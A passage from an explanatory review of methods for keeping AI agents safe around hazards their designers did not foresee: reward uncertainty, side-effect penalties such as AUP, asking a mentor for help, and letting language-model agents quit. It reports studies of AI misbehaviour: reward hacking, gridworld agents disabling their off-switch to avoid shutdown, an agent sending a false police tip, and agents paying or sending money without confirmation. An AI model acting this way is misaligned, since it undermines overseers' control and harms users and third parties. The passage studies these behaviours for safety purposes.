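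Bajgar and colleagues did not report cautious policies for the Atari games. They also note that the uncertainty estimates are trained only where data exist, so they recommend adding states the expert did not visit. Someone would still have to find states that resemble the novel hazard.

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) learns driving costs from expert drives across rough ground. The system also fills in parts of the map that the sensors have not seen clearly and estimates its own uncertainty. In tests on real vehicles, these two additions led to 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% faster driving, so caution need not make a robot slow. But the uncertainty is mostly about what lies behind a bush or over a rise, and the tests did not include a kind of hazard the designers had forgotten. During training, the system also learns a safe speed of zero for a small sample of the places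 where the expert did not drive, which is a simple form of default caution.

*Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) gives a four-legged robot separate maps of how bad the ground is and how unfamiliar it is. Operators can change the penalty for unfamiliar ground without retraining the predictor. The robot doesn't record unfamiliar ground as bad, but it still can't tell whether a strange patch is lava or gold.

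Language-model developers have a similar problem, because a model can learn to write unusual answers that its reward model scores too highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward when choosing among a model's answers. This works as long as the uncertainty measure is small for typical answers and large for atypical ones. The earlier experiments with neural networks showed that this is not guaranteed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the model against a set of plausible rewards.

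Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that averaging, worst-case planning and penalties on uncertainty are limits or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Here r is the uncertain reward, and β sets the degree of caution, from the average reward when β is very large to the worst case when β is close to zero. In the lava example, the short route scores −7.7 at β = 5 and −8.2 at β = 4. The dry route scores −8 at any β, so the robot crosses the lava at β = 5 and takes the dry route at β = 4. The three sampled weights are the same in both cases, so the designer cannot use them to choose β.

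More caution is not always safer. *Pessimism's Paradox*, a 2026 study of reasoning models, found that conservative training on recorded data can increase reward hacking when the model later continues to learn online. It traces part of the problem to online training that maximizes the average score of several reward models. Where those models disagree, the model being trained quickly finds answers that some of them wrongly score highly.

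## Penalizing side effects when the harms are not listed

Inverse reward design makes a robot cautious by having it consider what its designer might have wanted. A side-effect penalty instead discourages the robot from changing the environment or removing options in general, without considering the designer's intent or needing a list of specific harms.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a robot that has to cross a room quickly. A vase stands on the shortest path, and the reward does not account for vases, so without a penalty the robot walks into it. In their other example, a robot has to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette too. A penalty is more flexible because it can outweigh the small reward for saving a few seconds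 but still be outweighed by the large reward for making an omelette.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give a reason to expect a side-effect penalty to work for harms nobody listed. Damage usually interferes with many goals at once, as spilled paint does with every goal that needs a clean factory floor. If a robot keeps a wide range of goals achievable, it will probably keep the designers' real goal achievable too, and they can still correct its reward later.

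### Measuring lost options

Krakovna and colleagues' penalty, relative reachability, measures how much harder it has become to get to other states. The reachability of state y from state x is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where N_π(x;y) is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r, at most 1, makes distant states count for less. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty compares the current state s_t with a baseline state s′_t, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

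$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big)$$

S is the set of all states and |S| is their number, so d is the average loss of reachability. The agent receives its task reward minus β·d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues propose, uses goals instead of states. The designers supply auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which need have nothing to do with the task. Q_i(s,a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under R_i if it took action a in state s and then did its best for R_i. The action ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

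$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. The top of the fraction is the total change in what the agent could achieve, compared with doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses. The bottom removes the effect of the units in which the auxiliary rewards are expressed.

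Suppose the robot with the vase has two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and standing by the window. Each route counts as a single action, and the numbers are invented.

| Action | Q, flowers | Q, window | Total change | Scaled penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 5 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Walk around it | 5.8 | 4.2 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.9 |

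Without a penalty, the robot breaks the vase, because breaking it scores 1 and walking around it scores 0.9. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, breaking the vase scores 0.53 and walking around it scores 0.87. The robot walks around the vase whenever λ is above about 0.15.

One of these goals involves the vase, but designers do not have to choose goals with the vase in mind. Turner and colleagues found that five auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects, even though each reward gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. A rough calculation suggests why. If the vase is intact in half of all states, the best state for each random goal has an even chance of being one with an intact vase. Breaking the vase would put that state out of reach. The chance that at least one of five goals would lose its best state this way is 1 −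 (1/2)⁵, or 97%.

### Boxes in corners

The side-effects gridworld in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is a common small test. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step, and a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back later. A score hidden from the agent subtracts 10 for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents for a million steps each. Both earned high rewards without accounting for whether they could move the box back.

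Krakovna and colleagues used the same grid to compare penalties. A simple penalty for making the baseline state unreachable failed because both routes received the maximum penalty. Pushing the box to the right is also irreversible in a minor way, since the agent ends up on the other side of it. Relative reachability and a version of AUP came close to the best possible score because they penalize the corner route more heavily, as a box in the corner rules out many more states.

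Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet unrelated to its task. AUP achieved the best outcome in all five. An ordinary agent trapped the crate, bumped into the person and disabled the switch.

These agents learned in the same small grids where the researchers tested them. The auxiliary values came from 6,000 practice episodes, and the full version of AUP also planned with a perfect model of the grid. The reward did not depend on whether the crate was trapped, but the agent had plenty of evidence about what happens to a crate in a corner. The results show that a side-effect penalty can replace a list of harms, but not that it can replace knowledge of what actions do, which an agent may lack when it meets a novel hazard.

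### Performance and damage in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns neither add nor subtract points, but they are fragile, and a careless move can set off changes far away. The side-effect score compares the green cells after the agent's run with those that would have been there if it had never acted.

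Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for each cell that differed from its starting value. The table shows results on 100 fixed levels of each type. Each entry gives the share of the task completed, then the damage to green patterns as a share of the maximum.

| Penalty per changed cell | Building patterns | Removing patterns | Removing patterns, with random growth nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
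| 0 | 48%, 35% | 76%, 27% | 76%, 28% |
| 0.5 | 48%, 33% | 70%, 21% | 70%, 23% |
| 1.0 | 42%, 21% | 70%, 19% | 29%, 10% |
| 1.5 | 26%, 13% | 49%, 12% | 1%, 1% |

On still levels, a penalty of 1.0 for departures from the starting state prevented a fair amount of damage and reduced performance modestly. On levels with random growth, the agent became safe mainly by abandoning its task. At a penalty of 0.5 it still did the task, but it also destroyed yellow patterns that kept appearing spontaneously, because each new cell counted as a departure. Disturbance of the yellow patterns rose from 9%, about what chance alone produces, to 91%. In a separate task where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

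In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife. Random rewards over whole screens would have been too hard to learn, so they used a single auxiliary reward and produced it automatically:

1. For 100,000 steps the agent acts at random, while a network called an encoder learns to compress each view of the game into one number.
2. That number becomes the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learns Q for it.
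3. The researchers freeze the Q network. The agent then trains on its task for 3.9 million steps, with λ rising slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares the result with that of the same learning algorithm without a penalty. It covers the standard training schedules, and harder tasks had some extra training.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
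| Building patterns, easier levels | 28% | slightly higher |
| Removing patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building patterns, with random growth | 39% | 111% |

One auxiliary reward that nobody designed was enough to reduce damage in every task, though it was not arbitrary, because the encoder had learned from the game. A random projection of the screen worked well with random growth but helped only slightly elsewhere. The researchers suspect that destroying patterns lowers what an agent can achieve under most reward functions, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage.

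The largest reduction came in the easier building task, the only one on which the researchers had tuned the method. They also tested the agents on the same eight levels used for training. In a follow-up with more training levels, side effects tended to increase, but AUP still caused less damage than the unpenalized agent. One version of AUP did so even when every episode used a new level. The penalty therefore still reduced damage on new layouts, although all the layouts followed the same rules about how cells live and die.

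### What the agent's effects are compared with

The SafeLife agents destroyed yellow patterns to keep the world as it had been at the start. Preventing changes that the agent would not have caused is called interference. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with a sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent whose baseline is the starting state takes the dish off the belt. In the 2018 experiments, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility removed the dish when the baseline was the starting state and left it alone when the baseline was doing nothing.

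A baseline of doing nothing for the whole episode causes a different problem, called offsetting. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall off the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase departs from the baseline and the agent keeps being penalized for it. The agent can end the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, and agents in the experiments learned to do this.

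Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there, so the penalty ends. But this stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase onto the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had stopped acting. The remedy is to predict several steps ahead and compare "act, then do nothing" with "do nothing throughout".

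In the off-switch gridworld, the penalty for avoiding shutdown depends heavily on how far ahead the comparison looks. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1 for avoiding shutdown. A comparison with the shutdown itself would give a penalty of about 250. The version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) that looked one step ahead disabled the switch, and the version that looked nine steps ahead did not.

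This test also shows why AUP penalizes gains in what the agent can achieve, as well as losses. Avoiding shutdown is a gain, so an agent penalized only for losses would have no reason to leave the switch alone. Such an agent failed the test. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

All these comparisons assume that doing nothing is a sensible reference point, but an agent driving a car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley describe a worse possibility, in which the agent concludes that the least disruptive choice is to stop steering, because doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

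"Follow the road" would be a better default, but someone has to choose the default for each task, and the chosen behavior can itself cause harm. The car that cannot recognize ambulances blocks one by following the road. If following the road is also the baseline for measuring side effects, the car receives no penalty for blocking the ambulance.

### Keeping future tasks possible

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derive a penalty from a simple assumption, that the agent will get another, unknown task in the same place. They add a reward for leaving that task achievable:

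$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma^{\max\left(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T)\right)}\Big]$$

Here s_T is the state after T steps, and s′_T is the state that a default policy, such as doing nothing, would have reached by then. N_i(s) is the number of steps needed to reach the goal of future task i from state s, and F(i) is the probability of getting that task. In the experiments, every possible goal state was equally likely. D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that, where γ is the discount factor, and β is the weight.

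The maximum inside the exponent prevents interference. The agent gets credit for a future task only once both it and an imaginary agent that followed the default have reached the goal. If a customer would have eaten the sushi by default, the imaginary agent can never use that dish, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, where each action has a single possible result, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the default.

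They also compare the agent's effects with the default from the start of the task rather than from the previous step. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. A penalty based on the previous step applies when the agent opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Comparing with the default from the start of the task, when the door was shut, gives the agent a reason to close it.

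In gridworlds, the exact version of this method caused no side effects and no interference. A reward for being able to return to the starting state failed whenever the task required an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin. In the largest grid, the exact version ran out of memory, and a neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without any extra reward.

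The future-tasks method does not fully solve the problem of offsetting. In deterministic worlds it creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and in the 2018 experiments an agent using relative reachability with a do-nothing baseline and discounting put the rescued vase back on the belt. The 2020 tests did not include that case. Closing the door and returning the vase both restore what would have happened without the agent. People want the door closed and the vase saved, but the penalty includes no information about these preferences.

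In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) reach a similar trade-off by assuming instead that the agent learns its true objective only later. Until then, it has to balance the stated reward against its ability to do a range of future tasks.

### Choosing a weight without having seen the hazard

In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but designers facing a novel hazard have no such score.

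The 2020 paper sets the penalty weight λ without any knowledge of the hazard, by taking the highest value that still lets the agent complete its task. Turner and colleagues similarly suggest lowering λ until the agent acts effectively. In the vase example, doing nothing scores 0. Walking around the vase scores 0.9 − 0.04λ, which is above 0 when λ is below 22.5, while breaking the vase scores above 0 only when λ is below 1.43. As the designers lower λ from a high value, the robot's first useful action is therefore the detour.

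The rule works here because the penalty ranks the two routes correctly. The rule also requires the designers to watch the agent attempt the task at each penalty weight, which is risky if the hazard is already present.

### Which novel hazards a penalty can catch

A side-effect penalty catches a hazard if the agent predicts a change in what it could achieve, relative to the baseline. The table applies this test to some hazards.

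| Hazard | Options it removes | Does the penalty catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A robot falls downstairs and breaks | Nearly everything the robot could do | Yes, if it predicts the fall |
| A robot pulls a book from under a vase | Every task that needs the vase | Yes, if it predicts that the vase will fall |
| An agent deletes the only copy of a customer database | Every task that needs the records | Yes, if it predicts that they cannot be restored |
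| A gripper bruises someone's hand | Almost none | Hardly |
| An office assistant emails the salary list to all staff | None of its own | Usually not |
| A car blocks an ambulance by driving on | None of its own | No, if driving on is the default |

The salary list needs more care because a disclosure is strictly irreversible. If the agent's description of the world included what each employee knows, disclosing the salaries would make every state in which they are still secret unreachable, and relative reachability would penalize the loss of those states. But it would also penalize an email about a change of meeting room, since the staff cannot unlearn that either. When all states have equal weight, the penalty doesn't reflect that the salaries matter more than the room. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights for states from human feedback. That could solve the problem for salaries,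 but somebody would have to give feedback about secrets, which partly brings back the need to list harms.

The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police also left the agent able to do everything it could do before. Any harm would have been to the investigation and to anyone who matched the invented description.

### When the agent has not learned the consequences

Each "yes" in the table depends on a prediction, and agents learn their predictions from data too. Suppose the delivery robot from the warehouse without stairs has two auxiliary goals, reaching the charging dock and reaching the loading bay, each worth 5 if it stands still. Rolling off the top of a staircase would actually reduce both values to 0, for a scaled penalty of 10/10 = 1. But if the robot's Q networks were trained only on level floors, they might treat the staircase as more floor and predict values of 5.1 and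 4.9. The penalty would then be 0.2/10 = 0.02.

Suppose the safe alternative is a lift, which the networks rate at 4.8 for each goal because of the wait. The penalty for the lift is 0.4/10 = 0.04, twice the penalty for the stairs. The robot prefers the stairs even if both routes earn the same task reward, and raising λ strengthens the preference. The robot no longer needs a cost function that covers falls, but it still needs to predict accurately what a fall would do.

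The published methods depend on the agent's earlier experience. In the 2018 gridworlds, the agent learned reachability only from states and moves it had encountered. A state it had never visited counted as unreachable both before and after an action, so the agent received no penalty for losing access to it. The 2020 neural-network version drew its future tasks from 100 states the agent had already met. In SafeLife, the auxiliary Q network stayed frozen while the agent learned its task, so later experience could not correct it.

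In the 2018 method, the agent's table starts with every state marked unreachable from every other, and the agent adds routes as it discovers them. A state it enters for the first time therefore looks like a dead end and gets a high penalty. This happens to give the agent a useful default caution, but only if it recognizes the state as new, and the caution applies to a harmless new corridor as much as to a staircase. A neural network used in place of the table might not penalize new states this way, because it extrapolates from the states it has seen.

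Moving the gap is still worthwhile, because an agent can learn consequences without anyone labelling them as harmful. The safety critic in the earlier walking robot example missed overheating motors because its failure indicator registered only falls. If some of those motors burned out and the robot could no longer walk, an AUP agent would learn from the same records that overheating destroys most of its options. An agent can also learn consequences from other tasks, since dropped objects fall in a warehouse just as they do in a kitchen.

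An agent can also check its predictions against what happens, but no evidence will correct a cost of 0 assigned to a harm that nobody measures. If several learned models disagree about the consequences, the agent could use the most pessimistic one, as in risk-averse planning. This only helps if at least one of them predicts the danger. The models that recognized a vase resting on a book, but were close to chance at judging whether moving the book would cause harm, would be a poor basis for a penalty.

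### Penalties for language-model agents

Language models are trained on text about the consequences of a vast number of actions, so they may be able to fill some of this gap. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP but replaces the auxiliary Q values with scores from other models, called overseers. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a safe baseline action. The agent maximizes its own score minus λ times the penalty.

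They tested this on text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which records ethical violations such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each option for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The table shows the results from ten 100-step runs of one game.

| Target violation rate | Actual rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
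| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the option with fewest violations | 0% | 35.0 |

An overseer that scores honesty or trust can penalize the betrayal of a secret, which the original AUP would tend to miss because the betrayal removes no options. But the researchers had to choose the five topics, so this is again partly a list of harms, though a very general one.

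The method also sets λ automatically, by the rule

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where ℓ_t is the harm observed at step t, α is the target rate and η is the step size. With η = 0.1, as in the games, and a target of 5%, a violation with ℓ = 1 raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005. A hundred harmless steps lower it by 0.5, which is a large change, since λ peaked at 0.82 on average in those runs. So a long clean record makes the agent less cautious, even if the record is clean only because the hazard has not come up yet. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes. It also needs somebody to observe the harm, and a baseline action known to be safe.

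*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) aims to bound the probability that an agent takes an irreversible action, such as deleting a database or wiring a payment, before its task ends. The researchers built a filter from one scripted agent's logs, then tested it with that agent and three language models. Such a filter can work with agents that did not produce the logs, but it still depends on what the logs cover.

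Developers can also state the consequences directly. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) label every tool by its effect, from "read" to "destructive". They class sending an email as destructive, even though it deletes nothing, because the sender cannot make people forget what they have read. A count of the agent's own options would leave out this fact about disclosure, so a person has supplied it through the label. The agent has to propose any destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it. The label is coarse, however, and applies equally to emailing a leaked salary list and emailing a lunch invitation.

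Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on office tools. It made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks before training and none afterwards. They then tested it on shopping tools it had not seen. The original model had made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shopping tasks, but the two main fine-tuned versions made 24 and 37, often by paying without asking. These two versions were trained without the effect labels, and they seem to have linked asking for confirmation to the names of particular tools. Another version, trained with the labels in its tool descriptions and with some tools renamed, made 19 such calls, which is not a statistically significant improvement on 24.

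## Asking for help or stopping in unfamiliar situations

If an agent could recognize unfamiliar situations in general and then ask for help or stop, nobody would need to label the destructive actions in advance.

### Why the agent cannot work it out alone

Suppose the campus delivery robot comes to a door it has never opened. The door may lead to a shortcut that saves ten minutes on every future delivery, or to a stairwell. The robot will eventually fall down some stairs if it opens every new door, but it will miss the shortcut for good if it never opens any.

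Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the simplest version of this problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, and the other leads to low reward forever. Swapping the two actions' outcomes gives a second possible world that the agent can't tell apart from the first before it acts. Every rule does badly in at least one of these worlds, so none can guarantee a high reward.

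Most guarantees in reinforcement learning hold only if the agent can recover from every mistake or returns to the start after each attempt. Others compare the agent only with the best possible performance from the state it has reached, so an agent in Hell counts as a success because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Work on constrained Markov decision processes often gives the agent the exact constraint, or a policy known to be safe, before it starts. Designers can't provide either for a hazard they have overlooked. Risk-averse planning makes the agent leave the door shut, just as it made the robot avoid the pot of gold.

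Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in its place.

### Matching the mentor while asking less and less

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider only safety. At each step t the agent receives a description x_t of its situation and either chooses an action y_t or asks the mentor. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance that the action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Over T steps, the agent's overall chance is the product of its payoffs:

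$$\Pr(\text{no catastrophe}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Small risks compound quickly when payoffs are multiplied. If every payoff is 0.999, the average looks excellent, but the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only 37%. The agent learns only from what the mentor does. It never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

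Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to fall to zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

Their Theorem 4.1 proves that this is impossible in general. For any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero, there are worlds in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent cannot use what it learns in one section to tell which action is safe in the next.

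Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. With the payoffs in the proof, each wrong guess has an average risk of about 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a simpler pattern. The positive result, Theorem 5.2, assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. (For some families, the situations must also not be too concentrated in one place.) The algorithm then works as follows:

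1. It gives every candidate policy a weight. On a small random share of steps it asks the mentor, then lowers the weight of each policy that would have acted differently.
2. It picks a policy at random according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action.
3. It finds the most similar situation on record in which the mentor took the same action. If even that one is too different, the agent asks. Otherwise it acts.

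The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As the job's length T grows, regret and the rate of asking therefore both fall to zero. A longer job carries a lower total risk because the algorithm is given T in advance. When T is larger, it sets a stricter standard of similarity and asks about more situations.

The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. Theorem 10 proves that, under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero, even if some steps are irreversible and the number of possible states is infinite. The theorem compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor, so an agent that enters Hell when the mentor would have entered Heaven loses reward on every later step.

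The robot at the new door does not have to guess, because it can ask the mentor and then do what the mentor would do. But if the mentor does not know that the ice on the pond is thin, the robot may drive onto it too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

### When the dangerous case looks familiar

Both papers depend on an assumption called local generalization, that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. For a current situation x and an earlier one x′, it requires

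$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where π^m is the mentor's policy, L is a constant and the double bars measure distance. The left-hand side is how much safety the agent gains or loses by using the advice for x′ in situation x.

Suppose the robot describes the ground with two numbers, flatness and brightness. It has already asked for help on a frosty path, and the mentor drove on. The frozen pond is almost as flat and bright as the path, so their descriptions are only 0.05 apart. For a job of 1,000 steps, the 2025 paper's formula sets the threshold for asking at 0.1, so if the robot's current policy proposes driving on, the robot does so without asking.

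If the ice breaks 60% of the time and the mentor would have turned back safely, the inequality holds only if L is at least 0.6/0.05 = 12. The theorem allows an L that large, but its bound on the extra risk grows in proportion to L. For a job of more than 8,000 steps, the threshold would fall below 0.05 and the robot would ask for help.

The car's descriptions of the ambulance and the delivery van are identical, so the distance between them is zero, but the right action differs. No value of L can satisfy the assumption in this case, so the guarantee does not hold.

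In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues discuss spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps just above 3 mm, a description that records size as an ordinary number may violate the assumption. They reply that a better description would put the two spots far apart, and that the agent only needs a way to measure that distance, not the description itself.

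This is a reasonable answer for a known hazard, because a doctor who knows about the jump can build it into the measure. For a novel hazard, someone would have to build the measure without knowing which small differences matter. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building one remains an open problem.

### Why the bounds weaken with dimension

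The agent needs advice in every neighbourhood of situations it may meet, and the number of neighbourhoods grows quickly with the number of values used to describe a situation. If each value runs from 0 to 1 and a neighbourhood is 0.1 wide, two values give 100 neighbourhoods and ten give 10 billion.

The table uses the formulas in the 2025 paper. The last column leaves out constants, so it shows only how far the bound on the rate of asking has fallen after a million steps.

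| Values in the description (n) | Length of job at which the threshold falls to 0.05 | Bound on the rate of asking at a million steps, relative to its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 steps | 3% |
| 2 | 8,000 steps | 10% |
| 5 | 64 million steps | 32% |
| 10 | 200 trillion steps | 53% |

The bound on extra risk falls at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, as it would be for a camera image, which contains thousands of values.

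These are worst-case figures. A real robot might meet only a small fraction of the possible images, and the researchers expect that starting with recorded examples would considerably reduce the number of questions. But the theorem does not guarantee that an agent with a camera will need few questions within any realistic time.

### CoinRun agents that asked too late

In practice, an agent has to use imperfect signals, such as low confidence or an unusual image, to decide when to ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested such signals in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using the CoinRun agent that had learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. Whenever this agent asked for help, a mentor chose its next move. The mentor was another agent, trained with the coin in random places.

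The researchers first had the agent ask a mentor for help when it was unsure of its next move, using five measures of uncertainty. With each measure, the agent reached the coin more often than it did without a mentor, even when it rarely asked. But it asked mostly at the far right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin, and seldom when it met the coin on the way.

A late question can still help in CoinRun, because the mentor may be able to lead the agent back. If the agent had run past a warning sign into lava, it would have asked too late to prevent the harm.

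The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a method that learns what training images have in common and scores how unusual each new image is. It barely helped when applied to the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the image, but asking for help at random worked about as well, and clearly better than asking when the agent was unsure.

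Trinh and colleagues suspect that asking for help at random times is useful because the requests are spread throughout the level. Suppose the agent takes 20 steps to pass the coin. If it asks on a random 10% of steps, it has an 88% chance of asking at least once during those 20. An agent that waits until it reaches the wall to ask will not ask during any of those steps.

Two controllers were trained on the test levels themselves to decide when the mentor should take over, to see how much better an agent could do. The one that saw the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never without it. The other saw only the first agent's internal representation, and it asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

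Both controllers did far better than the methods that had no access to the test levels. But the result suggests that the original agent's internal representation does not include the coin, which the agent never needed to detect in training. If so, no signal based on that representation could show that the coin was in the wrong place.

### No signal works everywhere

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and a robot arm. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Simple confidence scores clearly beat Deep SVDD in ten environments.

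Deep SVDD had done better than confidence in Trinh and colleagues' test. The kind of change may explain the difference. CoinRun was also among the 19 environments, but there the target levels were harder and the coin had not moved. Low confidence is a useful sign that an agent lacks the skill for a hard level, but it is less useful when a skilled agent has overlooked something.

Designers also have to set the threshold for asking before the agent meets the target task, and they face the same trade-off between missed hazards and needless questions as with a blind-spot model. Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds using only source tasks, by simulating an undertrained copy of the agent asking the fully trained agent for help. In most environments, these thresholds were nearly as good as those chosen on the target task. However, the undertrained copy struggles because it lacks practice, not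 because its tasks contain a new hazard. To use this method, designers also need a rough idea of how badly the agent will do in the target task.

### Giving language-model agents permission to quit

An agent with no mentor available can still stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents would stop if told they could. They used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the responses of 36 sets of tools, including ones for bank accounts, medical records and door locks. In these tasks, the user means no harm but leaves out something important. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *Designing for Doubt* that even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time when ToolEmu first appeared.

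Bonagiri and colleagues ran 12 models with three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention quitting. The second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences for any available action, or if it needed more information to act safely.

One user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to "the wallet address" saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the baseline prompt, the agent sends everything to the first one. With permission to quit, it notices the ambiguity but sends the money anyway. With the instruction to quit, it stops and asks which address is right.

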